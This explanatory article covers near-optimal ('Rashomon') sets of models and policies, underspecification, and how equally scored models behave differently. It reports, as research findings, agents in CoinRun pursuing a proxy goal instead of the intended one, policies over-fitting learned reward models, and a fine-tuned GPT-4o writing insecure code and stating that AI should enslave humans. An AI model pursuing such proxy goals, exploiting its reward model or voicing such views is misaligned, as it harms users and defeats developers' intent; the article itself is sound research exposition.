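# What goes wrong when secondary objectives are optimized inside the set of near-optimal policies

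## What is the set of near-optimal policies?

In machine learning, the near-optimal set for a task contains every candidate system whose score is within a small margin of the best score. Many researchers call this the Rashomon set. The candidates may be policies, which are rules for choosing actions, or predictive models such as classifiers. Systems in the set can behave differently despite their similar scores, so developers choose among them to pursue a further goal, such as fairness between groups or resemblance to human behavior.

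### Agents, policies and return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. A Markov decision process models this loop mathematically by specifying the states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

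*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, uses the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The state is the robot's battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. The reward is 1 for each can collected and −3 if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might always search when the battery is high and, when it is low, recharge with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1.

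A policy's quality depends on its total reward over time. Because the process may never end, this total is usually discounted, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The policy's return is its expected discounted total. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

Return compresses a policy into one number. The occupancy measure keeps much more: it is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the policy's statistical "footprint". Written out step by step, it is

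$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\,\bigr],$$

where pₜ(s, a) is the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s and takes action a at time step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The dynamics of the environment limit which footprints are possible, because the time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, either from starting there or from earlier states and actions that lead into it. The can-collecting robot cannot spend all its time searching on a high battery, since searching drains the battery. Return is then the average reward over the footprint, scaled up by the length of the future that the discounting takes into account:

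$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

This formula also explains how different policies can have the same return. Shifting time from one state and action to another with the same reward changes a policy's footprint without changing its return. What a policy does in states it almost never reaches also has little effect on its return, as long as rewards aren't extreme.

### Defining the set

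A classifier is a simpler case. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns a label, such as "will repay". In the standard setting, its answer doesn't affect which input comes next, so there is no footprint to track. Its accuracy is the share of held-out examples (those not used in training) that it labels correctly. Its loss measures error, and in the simplest case is one minus the accuracy.

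For such models, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the near-optimal set as every model f whose loss L(f) is at most the best loss L* plus a tolerance ε:

$$\{\,f : L(f)\le L^{*}+\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The definition for policies has the same shape with the sign turned round, since a high return is good and a high loss is bad. In Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, it contains every policy π whose value is at least the best value minus ε:

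$$\{\,\pi : V^{\pi}\ge V^{*}-\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Increasing ε can add members to either set but never removes any. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in work on classifiers the tolerance usually corresponds to a 1 to 3% drop in accuracy.

The set these formulas define depends on the pool of candidate policies, the data, and the scale of ε. Shihab and colleagues define their set relative to a class of policies that someone might actually deploy, such as the output of one training pipeline, and a wider class may contain many more near-optimal policies. Nobody can list the full set for neural networks, so Apicella and colleagues train many copies of a network and keep those within ε of the best copy. Hsu and colleagues distinguish the true set, which depends on the loss over the whole population, from the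 set obtained from a finite sample. Shihab and colleagues scale value to lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.01 on their scale equals a tolerance of 1 on the return as defined above.

Near-optimality can be defined on more than one performance measure. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, give each measure its own tolerance and treat two models as interchangeable only if they differ by no more than that tolerance on every measure.

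The definition above compares returns from the start of the process. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the traditional, stricter definition, which requires a policy to come within ε of the best achievable value in every state. A policy can meet the first definition and fall far short of the second. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a policy that is optimal from the start also takes optimal actions in every situation it can reach, but a policy that is only ε-optimal at the start need not remain ε-optimal later.

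Suppose the best policy earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100 at γ = 0.99, and another policy earns 1 for 500 steps and nothing afterwards. Because of discounting, the second policy still has a return of about 99.3, so it belongs to the set at a tolerance of 1. But from step 500 onward its value is 0, while the best policy's is 100. A small tolerance on the starting return therefore does little to constrain behavior that comes late or in rare states. The strict definition excludes policies like this one.

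### Where the name comes from

The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*. In the film, witnesses to a violent incident give very different accounts of it in court. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used the title for the observation that a class of models often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error.

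Breiman's easiest example was linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. With 30 variables to choose from, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five. An analyst usually keeps the five-variable equation with the lowest error, but many others generally come within 1% of it. Breiman wrote out three such equations. No variable appears in all three, and the variables that seem to matter depend on which equation is chosen. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

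Breiman coined the term but did not claim to have discovered the effect. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman quoted McCullagh and Nelder, who had warned statisticians in 1989 that data often support several models almost equally.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses "Rashomon" only for policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but differ internally, for instance in which input features they rely on. This set is much narrower than the set of near-optimal policies. Its members behave identically, at least while the environment stays as it was in training, so a developer who cares only about behavior has no reason to prefer one over another. The wider sense is therefore the useful one when there is a secondary objective.

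### Measuring distance from a reference

Choosing a policy by a secondary objective requires a way to score that objective. When the objective is to resemble a reference, such as human behavior, a common score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit.

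The divergence between two policies depends on the order in which they are compared. Suppose that in some situation human drivers brake with probability 0.9 and a learned policy brakes with probability 0.5. The divergence from humans to policy is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), while the divergence from policy to humans is about 0.51. If the policy never braked, the first figure would be infinite, because braking, which humans often do, would have zero probability under the policy.

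In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They point out that a policy could satisfy this reward while driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, so they fitted an anchor policy to imitate recorded human driving. They then added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the KL divergence from the anchor to the new policy. The penalty averages over the situations the new policy gets into, so it does not directly constrain what that policy would do in situations it avoids.

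### Three quantities in one example

In a case like this, the reward is the primary metric, the score that decides whether a policy is good enough. Closeness to human driving is the secondary objective, the goal used to choose among policies that pass. Neither measures everything that can go wrong. For example, if the reward counts only the car's own arrivals, collisions and departures from the road, the car might cause an unmeasured harm by forcing a cyclist off the road without touching them.

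The following example is invented. Four driving policies have these properties, with the last column giving the share of trips on which the unmeasured harm occurs:

| Policy | Return | Human-likeness (0 to 1) | Unmeasured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.4 | 1% |
| B | 99.5 | 0.6 | 1% |
| C | 99.2 | 0.9 | 5% |
| D | 97 | 0.95 | 2% |

A developer sets a tolerance and then picks the most human-like policy within it. At a tolerance of 0.6, only A and B qualify, and the developer picks B. At a tolerance of 1, C also qualifies and is more human-like than B, so the developer picks C. At a tolerance of 3, all four qualify, and the developer picks D.

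The developer sees only the middle two columns. As the tolerance widens, return falls from 99.5 to 99.2 to 97, while human-likeness rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 0.95. A wider tolerance only adds candidates, so the best available human-likeness cannot fall, and any newly chosen policy must have a lower return than the one it replaces, or it would have qualified before. Harm, shown in the last column, rises from 1% to 5% and then falls to 2%, because nothing in the procedure ties it to either score. A cautious developer who narrowed the tolerance from 3 to 1, believing that staying closer to the best return is safer, would raise harm from 2% to 5%.

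### Ties, near-ties and random seeds

At a tolerance of zero, the set contains only policies that tie exactly for the best primary score, so choosing among them doesn't lower that score. Shihab and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every state gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including those that take one unusual action only on a single hidden branch. With a positive tolerance ε, the set also includes near-ties, and the developer may give up as much as ε of the primary score to gain on the secondary objective.

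How common exact ties are depends on the reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that when rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the chance that two different patterns of visits to states are both optimal is zero, although several patterns may well be ε-optimal. But engineers tend to write rewards with a few round values, like the 1, 0 and −1 in the driving study, which make ties much more likely. Classifiers can tie because accuracy on a finite test set depends only on how many examples are classified correctly. Two models that each get 8,670 of 10,000 images right tie on that test, even if one would do better on the next million.

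A developer may deliberately choose a model from the set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes practitioners who do this using criteria such as interpretability, fairness or robustness. Probably far more often, nobody chooses. Training starts from random numbers determined by a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a different model. Apicella and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, their accuracy averaged 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes a training procedure as defining a probability distribution over the set, with the model people use typically being a single draw from it. Researchers use the term underspecification when training and testing don't determine which of several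 differently behaving models is produced.

Ganesh and colleagues add conventional choices as a middle category between intention and chance. An example is adopting a popular architecture without checking its effects. They expect most real decisions to mix all three.

Picking a near-optimal policy at random and picking one for human-likeness lead to different amounts of harm. Suppose, in the invented example, that a seed is equally likely to pick any policy within the tolerance, though real training does not draw evenly. At a tolerance of 1, the expected harm from a random pick is about 2.3%, whereas choosing for human-likeness gives 5% every time. At a tolerance of 3, the random pick averages 2.25% and choosing for human-likeness gives 2%.

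## How large is the set, and what are its typical members like?

The invented example above had four policies, but real near-optimal sets can have far too many members to list. A developer who searches one therefore needs some idea of how large it is and what a typical member is like. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, whose near-optimal sets are easier to count than those of policies.

### The Rashomon ratio

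Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, measure size with the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models in a class that belong to the near-optimal set. For a class with finitely many models,

$$\text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{\text{number of near-optimal models}}{\text{number of models in the class}}.$$

For a continuous class, volumes replace the counts. The class might be all decision trees up to some depth. A decision tree classifies an input by asking yes-or-no questions about it, and its depth is the most questions it can ask about any one input.

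Semenova and colleagues estimated the ratio for trees of depth seven on 38 public datasets, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷%, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰% or less. Even a large set is therefore a tiny fraction of its class, but it can still have an enormous number of members because the class is so big. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four and, by the same kind of count, more than 10¹⁴⁸ of depth seven. A ratio of 10⁻³⁷% would leave over 10¹⁰⁰ of the depth-seven trees in the set.

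The preprint *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recommends computing the ratio over functions or patterns of predictions, because a ratio over parameters may be a poor substitute. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions.

### Why noisy outcomes enlarge the set

Some outcomes depend partly on chance. Whether a borrower repays may depend on an illness that no one could predict from the application form. This kind of noise brings the error rates of different models closer together.

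Suppose random noise reverses 20% of the labels. If the best model was wrong on 10% of cases, it is now wrong on 26%, because it misses a fifth of the 90% it had right and four fifths of the 10% it had wrong. A model that was wrong on 12% is now wrong on 27.2%. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 points to 1.2, so at a tolerance of 1.5 points the second model enters the set. In general, reversing a share ρ of the labels at random multiplies every gap in error between models by 1 − 2ρ. Semenova and colleagues proved in 2022 that random label noise cannot shrink the set when error is measured over the whole population. The noise may leave the set unchanged if no model outside it was close enough to the boundary to get in.

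*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another way noise can raise the ratio, through the analyst's choice of model class. Noise makes the error measured on a sample more variable, so a model that fits its training data well tends to do worse on new data. The analyst notices this during validation and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in a simpler class is good, because each extra level of depth adds bad trees faster than good ones. In the paper's calculations on 14 datasets, the ratio fell as the trees got deeper. Switching to a simpler class raises the ratio by shrinking the class and doesn't by itself create any new good models.

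To test the effect of noise while keeping the class fixed, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and recounted the near-optimal trees of depth four. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. They say the evidence for this link comes mostly from experiments like this one rather than from tight mathematical bounds.

The 2022 experiments also found large ratios on clean datasets, where models reached high accuracy, so noise isn't the only cause of large sets. A simple case shows how both noisy and clean data can produce them. Take two groups whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width, and let each model be a cutoff between them. Many cutoffs perform about equally when the curves overlap heavily, because they all do poorly, and when the curves are far apart, because any cutoff in the gap does well. In numerical checks, Semenova and colleagues found that the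 set was smallest in between, when the two averages were about two standard deviations apart. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), most real tabular datasets seem to have large sets, but it is easy to construct data with a tiny one.

### Why a large set is likely to contain simple models

Simplicity is a common secondary objective, since people can check a short decision tree by hand. In their basic argument, Semenova, Rudin and Parr treat simple models as random picks from a complex class. If 0.0053% of the models in that class are near-optimal and there are 100,000 simple models, the chance that none of the simple models is near-optimal is about 0.5%.

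However, simple models are not drawn at random, and the measured ratios are far below 0.0053%. At a ratio of 10⁻³⁷%, the same argument would require about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models. Another theorem in the paper drops the random draw and assumes instead that every near-optimal complex model has a simple model close to it, and that similar models have similar losses. The set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of well-separated points that fit inside it. How far this applies to a given problem depends on how well the simple class covers the complex one, which is hard to check.

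In experiments on the datasets with the largest estimated ratios, five standard methods came within about 5 points of one another in accuracy. The methods ranged from logistic regression and single trees to large ensembles of trees. Developers can use this as an easy test, since similar results from very different methods suggest a large set. The test is imperfect, because the methods also performed alike on some datasets with small estimated ratios.

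The coverage argument should also apply to other secondary objectives when models with the desired property lie close to most good models. It provides no guarantee when the property is rare.

### The true set, the measured set and the reachable part

The true set depends on error over the whole population, so nobody can observe it directly. Measuring error on a sample blurs small differences between models. For example, an accuracy of 87% measured on 10,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points. The measured set may therefore wrongly include some models and leave out others.

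Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, suggest basing the tolerance on the sampling uncertainty in measured test performance, which typically halves when the amount of test data quadruples. Such a tolerance shrinks as data accumulate, whereas one based on how much accuracy a developer is willing to give up need not.

Training usually reaches only part of the set. Apicella and colleagues note that their pools of retrained networks cover only the near-optimal models that their training procedures produce. Hsu and Calmon point out that any measure of disagreement based on such a partial collection is an underestimate, because adding the missing models could only increase it.

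### Listing and sampling the members

Two programs, TreeFARMS and SORTeD, can list the whole measured set exactly for sparse decision trees, which have few leaves (final branches). They score a tree by its number of mistakes plus a penalty for each leaf. Their running time and memory use grow exponentially with tree depth and the number of features.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, a faster program that doesn't guarantee a complete list. PRAXIS builds trees from the top down. For each question it could add next, a fast approximate method completes the tree on both branches. If the completed tree scores too badly to belong to the set, PRAXIS drops that question. It can therefore miss a good tree when the fast method completes a branch worse than a slower method would. On 22 datasets for which the exact list was available, PRAXIS found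 at least 98% of the trees on average. On one dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took more than 34 hours.

Other model classes need different methods. In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, the set is an ellipsoid whose volume has an exact formula. For generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, researchers sample weights around the best solution.

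For neural networks, Hsu and Calmon compared retraining from different seeds with a directed search. For a given input and class, they adjusted a trained network's weights to raise the probability of that class, and stopped when its loss became too high for it to stay in the set. This search found more variation in predictions than there was among 100 networks trained from different seeds. Optimizing a secondary objective is also a directed search, so it may well find members unlike any found by retraining.

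### Typical members use up the tolerance

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, did not restrict themselves to any class of models. They treat a model simply as a list of yes-or-no decisions about N people, which makes 2ᴺ possible models. The best list gives each person the more probable label. If pᵢ is the true probability that person i has a positive outcome, reversing the decision about that person lowers expected accuracy by |2pᵢ − 1|/N. The near-optimal set contains every list whose reversals cost no more than ε in total:

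$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{reversed}}|2p_i-1|\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

Reversing a nearly even decision barely worsens performance on the primary objective. Dai and colleagues call this the largest possible set because it includes lists that ordinary training might never produce.

For large N, the set contains roughly B(ε)ᴺ models, where B rises from 1 toward 2 as the tolerance ε grows. On German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan records, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points raised B from 1.16 to 1.32, which increased the set from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ models to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. Even the larger set is less than a 10⁻¹⁸¹ fraction of all possible lists.

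Dai and colleagues also proved that, as N grows, the average member comes to use the entire tolerance. The proof requires ε to be less than half the average value of |2pᵢ − 1|, a condition that held easily for the datasets they studied.

Counting shows why. Suppose there are 100 people, and for each of them the best decision has a 55% chance of being right. Changing a decision lowers that chance to 45%, which costs 0.1 points of overall accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, a model may change up to five decisions:

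| Decisions changed | Accuracy given up (points) | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 75,287,520 |

Of about 79.4 million admissible models, 75.3 million, or 95%, change exactly five decisions, because there are many more ways to choose five people out of 100 than to choose four or fewer. For the same reason, the set grows rapidly with tolerance. Doubling the tolerance to 1 point allows ten changes and increases the set to about 19.4 trillion models, some 245,000 times as many.

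Reversing some real decisions lowers performance more than reversing others, so Dai and colleagues tested the result with Gibbs sampling. The method starts from the best list of decisions and revisits the people one at a time in random order. If the list would stay in the set with the best decision for that person reversed, a coin toss determines whether to reverse it. If it would not, the person keeps the best decision. After many passes, every list in the set is equally likely to be drawn. On all three of their datasets, the sampled models performed worse than the best model by almost exactly the full tolerance.

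Dai and colleagues also trained logistic regression models in the ordinary way, with varied settings, and kept those within the tolerance. On average, these models fell short of the best score by only about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit, 15% on Adult (a dataset about income) and 2% on a health dataset. Training for accuracy moves models toward the best score, whereas a model drawn uniformly at random from the largest possible set lands near its edge.

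The accuracy a developer gives up therefore depends on how they choose a model as well as on the tolerance. Dai and colleagues' search for the fairest model, which a later section covers, used the whole tolerance until no disparity remained. They advise companies to set the largest tolerance those companies can accept, since this gives the search more models to choose from. But a wider tolerance may also admit candidates that do more unmeasured harm, like policy C in the driving example.

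### Rashomon capacity

A count of models doesn't show how much they disagree about a particular person. Hsu and Calmon proposed Rashomon capacity to measure this for one input at a time. Each model i in the set assigns the input x a probability for every class, and together these form a distribution hᵢ(x). The capacity measures how far these distributions spread around a central distribution q, using KL divergence with logarithms to base 2:

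$$m(x)=2^{C(x)},\qquad C(x)=\max_{w}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(h_i(x)\,\|\,q\bigr).$$

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. For any choice of weights, q is the center that minimizes the average divergence, and the capacity uses the weights that make this minimum as large as possible. (For infinite sets, the maximum becomes a limit.) The capacity is 1 when all the models give identical probabilities. It reaches the number of classes when, for every class, some model is certain that the input belongs to it.

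Hsu and Calmon give an example in which the set with fewer models has the larger capacity. The three models in one set assign an input probabilities of 45%, 50% and 60% for the first of two classes, and their capacity is about 1.01. The two models in the other set assign 85% and 10%, and their capacity is about 1.37. That may seem low, since the maximum for two classes is 2, and Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the measure can look small even when scores vary a lot.

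However large the set is, a few of its members, at most as many as there are classes, are enough to determine the capacity for one input. A small collection can also represent most of the variation across a whole dataset. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, ten well-chosen networks showed most of the variation found among 163. A later section discusses a capacity for policies, defined on occupancy measures.

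### Three kinds of multiplicity

Apicella and colleagues separate three properties that researchers often group together. Solution-space multiplicity is the number of near-optimal models. Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about individual inputs, measured as the share of held-out examples on which at least two models in the set disagree. Decision-basis multiplicity means that models give the same answer but rely on different features. Gross and colleagues use "Rashomon" for policies in a narrow sense close to decision-basis multiplicity.

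They trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest near-optimal sets, because it spread the networks' accuracies more widely and left fewer close to the best. In one comparison on recordings of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.7 points with different starting weights and 0.8 with different dropout.

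Models within those smaller sets nevertheless disagreed more about individual cases, although adding a model to a set can never reduce this measure of disagreement. Disagreement also varied by task, reaching about 50% of the images on CIFAR-10 but typically staying below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

To study decision-basis multiplicity, Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same input. They used four methods to score how much each feature contributed to the answer, then compared the highest-scoring features. Networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer of these features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. This difference was smaller for images, where widening the tolerance also had little effect on the overlap. The scores are only indirect evidence of how a network reached its answer.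 The experiments used a different kind of network for images than for tables, so either the data or the network could explain the smaller difference.

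## How differently can equally scored models behave?

Equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases, as Apicella and colleagues' retrained networks did. These disagreements may be harmless if they fall at random on hard cases. They are more serious if the models have learned different rules, because those rules can give very different results when the data change.

### Underspecification

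*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), is the main early study of this problem. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Growth of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 equally well, but infections peak at about 6% of the population with the first pair and about 30% with the second.

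D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which using a misleading clue improves the score. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and retraining would have produced the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, a model without the defect would score just as well, but training may not produce one.

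To detect underspecification, they retrained each pipeline several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the models scored about equally. Then they ran stress tests, which check properties that the ordinary held-out score does not measure. Some compared accuracy across subgroups, and others used data that differed from the training data in a known way or changed one detail of an input to see whether the output changed. They also checked whether the ordinary score predicted the stress-test result. If it did, the models weren't equivalent and the tolerance was too wide.

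### Results in vision, medicine and language

For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger dataset. The stress tests used corrupted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

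| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. Ordinary test accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on corrupted images. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar accuracy, but pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Average accuracy on a stress test can therefore hide disagreement between models, as the primary metric can.

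The medical results were more mixed. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test. Only 287 images came from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Ten other models, which classified skin conditions, varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. Chance could explain most of that variation, except possibly on one skin type.

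D'Amour and colleagues also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Hospitals usually run routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing and choice of tests reflect hospital practice as well as the patient's condition. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models got worse by different amounts. After these changes, two models that differed only in their random seed changed very different numbers of decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without timestamps scored just as well on the unaltered test data.

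The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies' scores correlated with human judgments at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured whether each copy rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as more similar to one about a man or one about a woman. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. This correlation was only weakly related to accuracy, so a developer could probably have chosen a copy with weaker gender associations with little loss of accuracy.

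McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a more extreme case. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and any two agreed on 93.1% of its examples on average. The researchers then used a harder test in which sentences share words but differ in structure. Some pairs swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

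The worst models had apparently learned that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words, a shortcut that works well on ordinary data. But the 100 models were reasonably consistent with each other on five of the harder test's six categories, so training had determined much of their behavior.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study of whether the models had learned distinct solutions. The study grouped the 100 models by mode connectivity, which is whether a path of low-loss models joins two trained models. These groups nearly matched those based on the models' results on the word-overlap sentences. The shortcut and the better rule therefore seem to occupy separate regions of low loss, and small arbitrary differences in training can lead to either one.

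### Agents that learn a different goal

In one reinforcement learning version of this problem, retraining does not reveal the alternative. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On those levels, the policies of going to the coin and going right produce the same behavior and the same return. These two policies form a Rashomon set in the narrow sense used by Gross and colleagues.

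When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

A success rate can hide whether an agent is seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would pick up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

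Langosco and colleagues saw the same misbehavior with several training seeds, probably because going right was easier to learn than the intended goal. A developer who retrained the agent and compared the copies would have found little variation, even though the training levels were consistent with more than one goal. Different parts of the same agent learned different substitutes for the intended goal. The part that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but the part that chooses actions kept moving the agent right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time.

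More varied training levels helped. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before agents stopped relying on its usual location. How much variety is needed evidently depends on the task. *CoinRun* also reports success with an algorithm that kept learning on the new levels without receiving any reward there.

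### Reward models

In training chatbots, the score itself often comes from a learned model. A reward model rates possible responses to a prompt after learning from examples in which people preferred one response to another. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response y₂ to y₁ depends only on the difference between their ratings r:

$$P(y_2\succ y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_2)-r(y_1))}}.$$

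Adding 10 to every rating for a prompt therefore gives another reward model that fits the data exactly as well. Both models always rate the same response highest, so this kind of tie does no harm when a developer uses one reward model alone.

Other near-ties have larger effects. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small language model with five seeds and fine-tuned each copy with five more, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Within each set, the models were nearly equal in accuracy. For example, the largest models averaged 71.4% on judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue and at every size tested.

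Choosing the best of 16 responses is fairly mild optimization, since it shifts the response distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. Reinforcement learning against one reward model increased disagreement between reward models, because it produced responses unlike those in the preference data. The trained policy became closely fitted to the reward model used to train it.

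Combining several reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining seeds, but it didn't correct mistakes that all the models shared. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Later research looked for more efficient ways to combine reward models, but according to Eisenstein and colleagues it used only models that shared a pretraining run, which are less varied.

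### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025, researchers reported an example in large language models. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment pointing them out. On new coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

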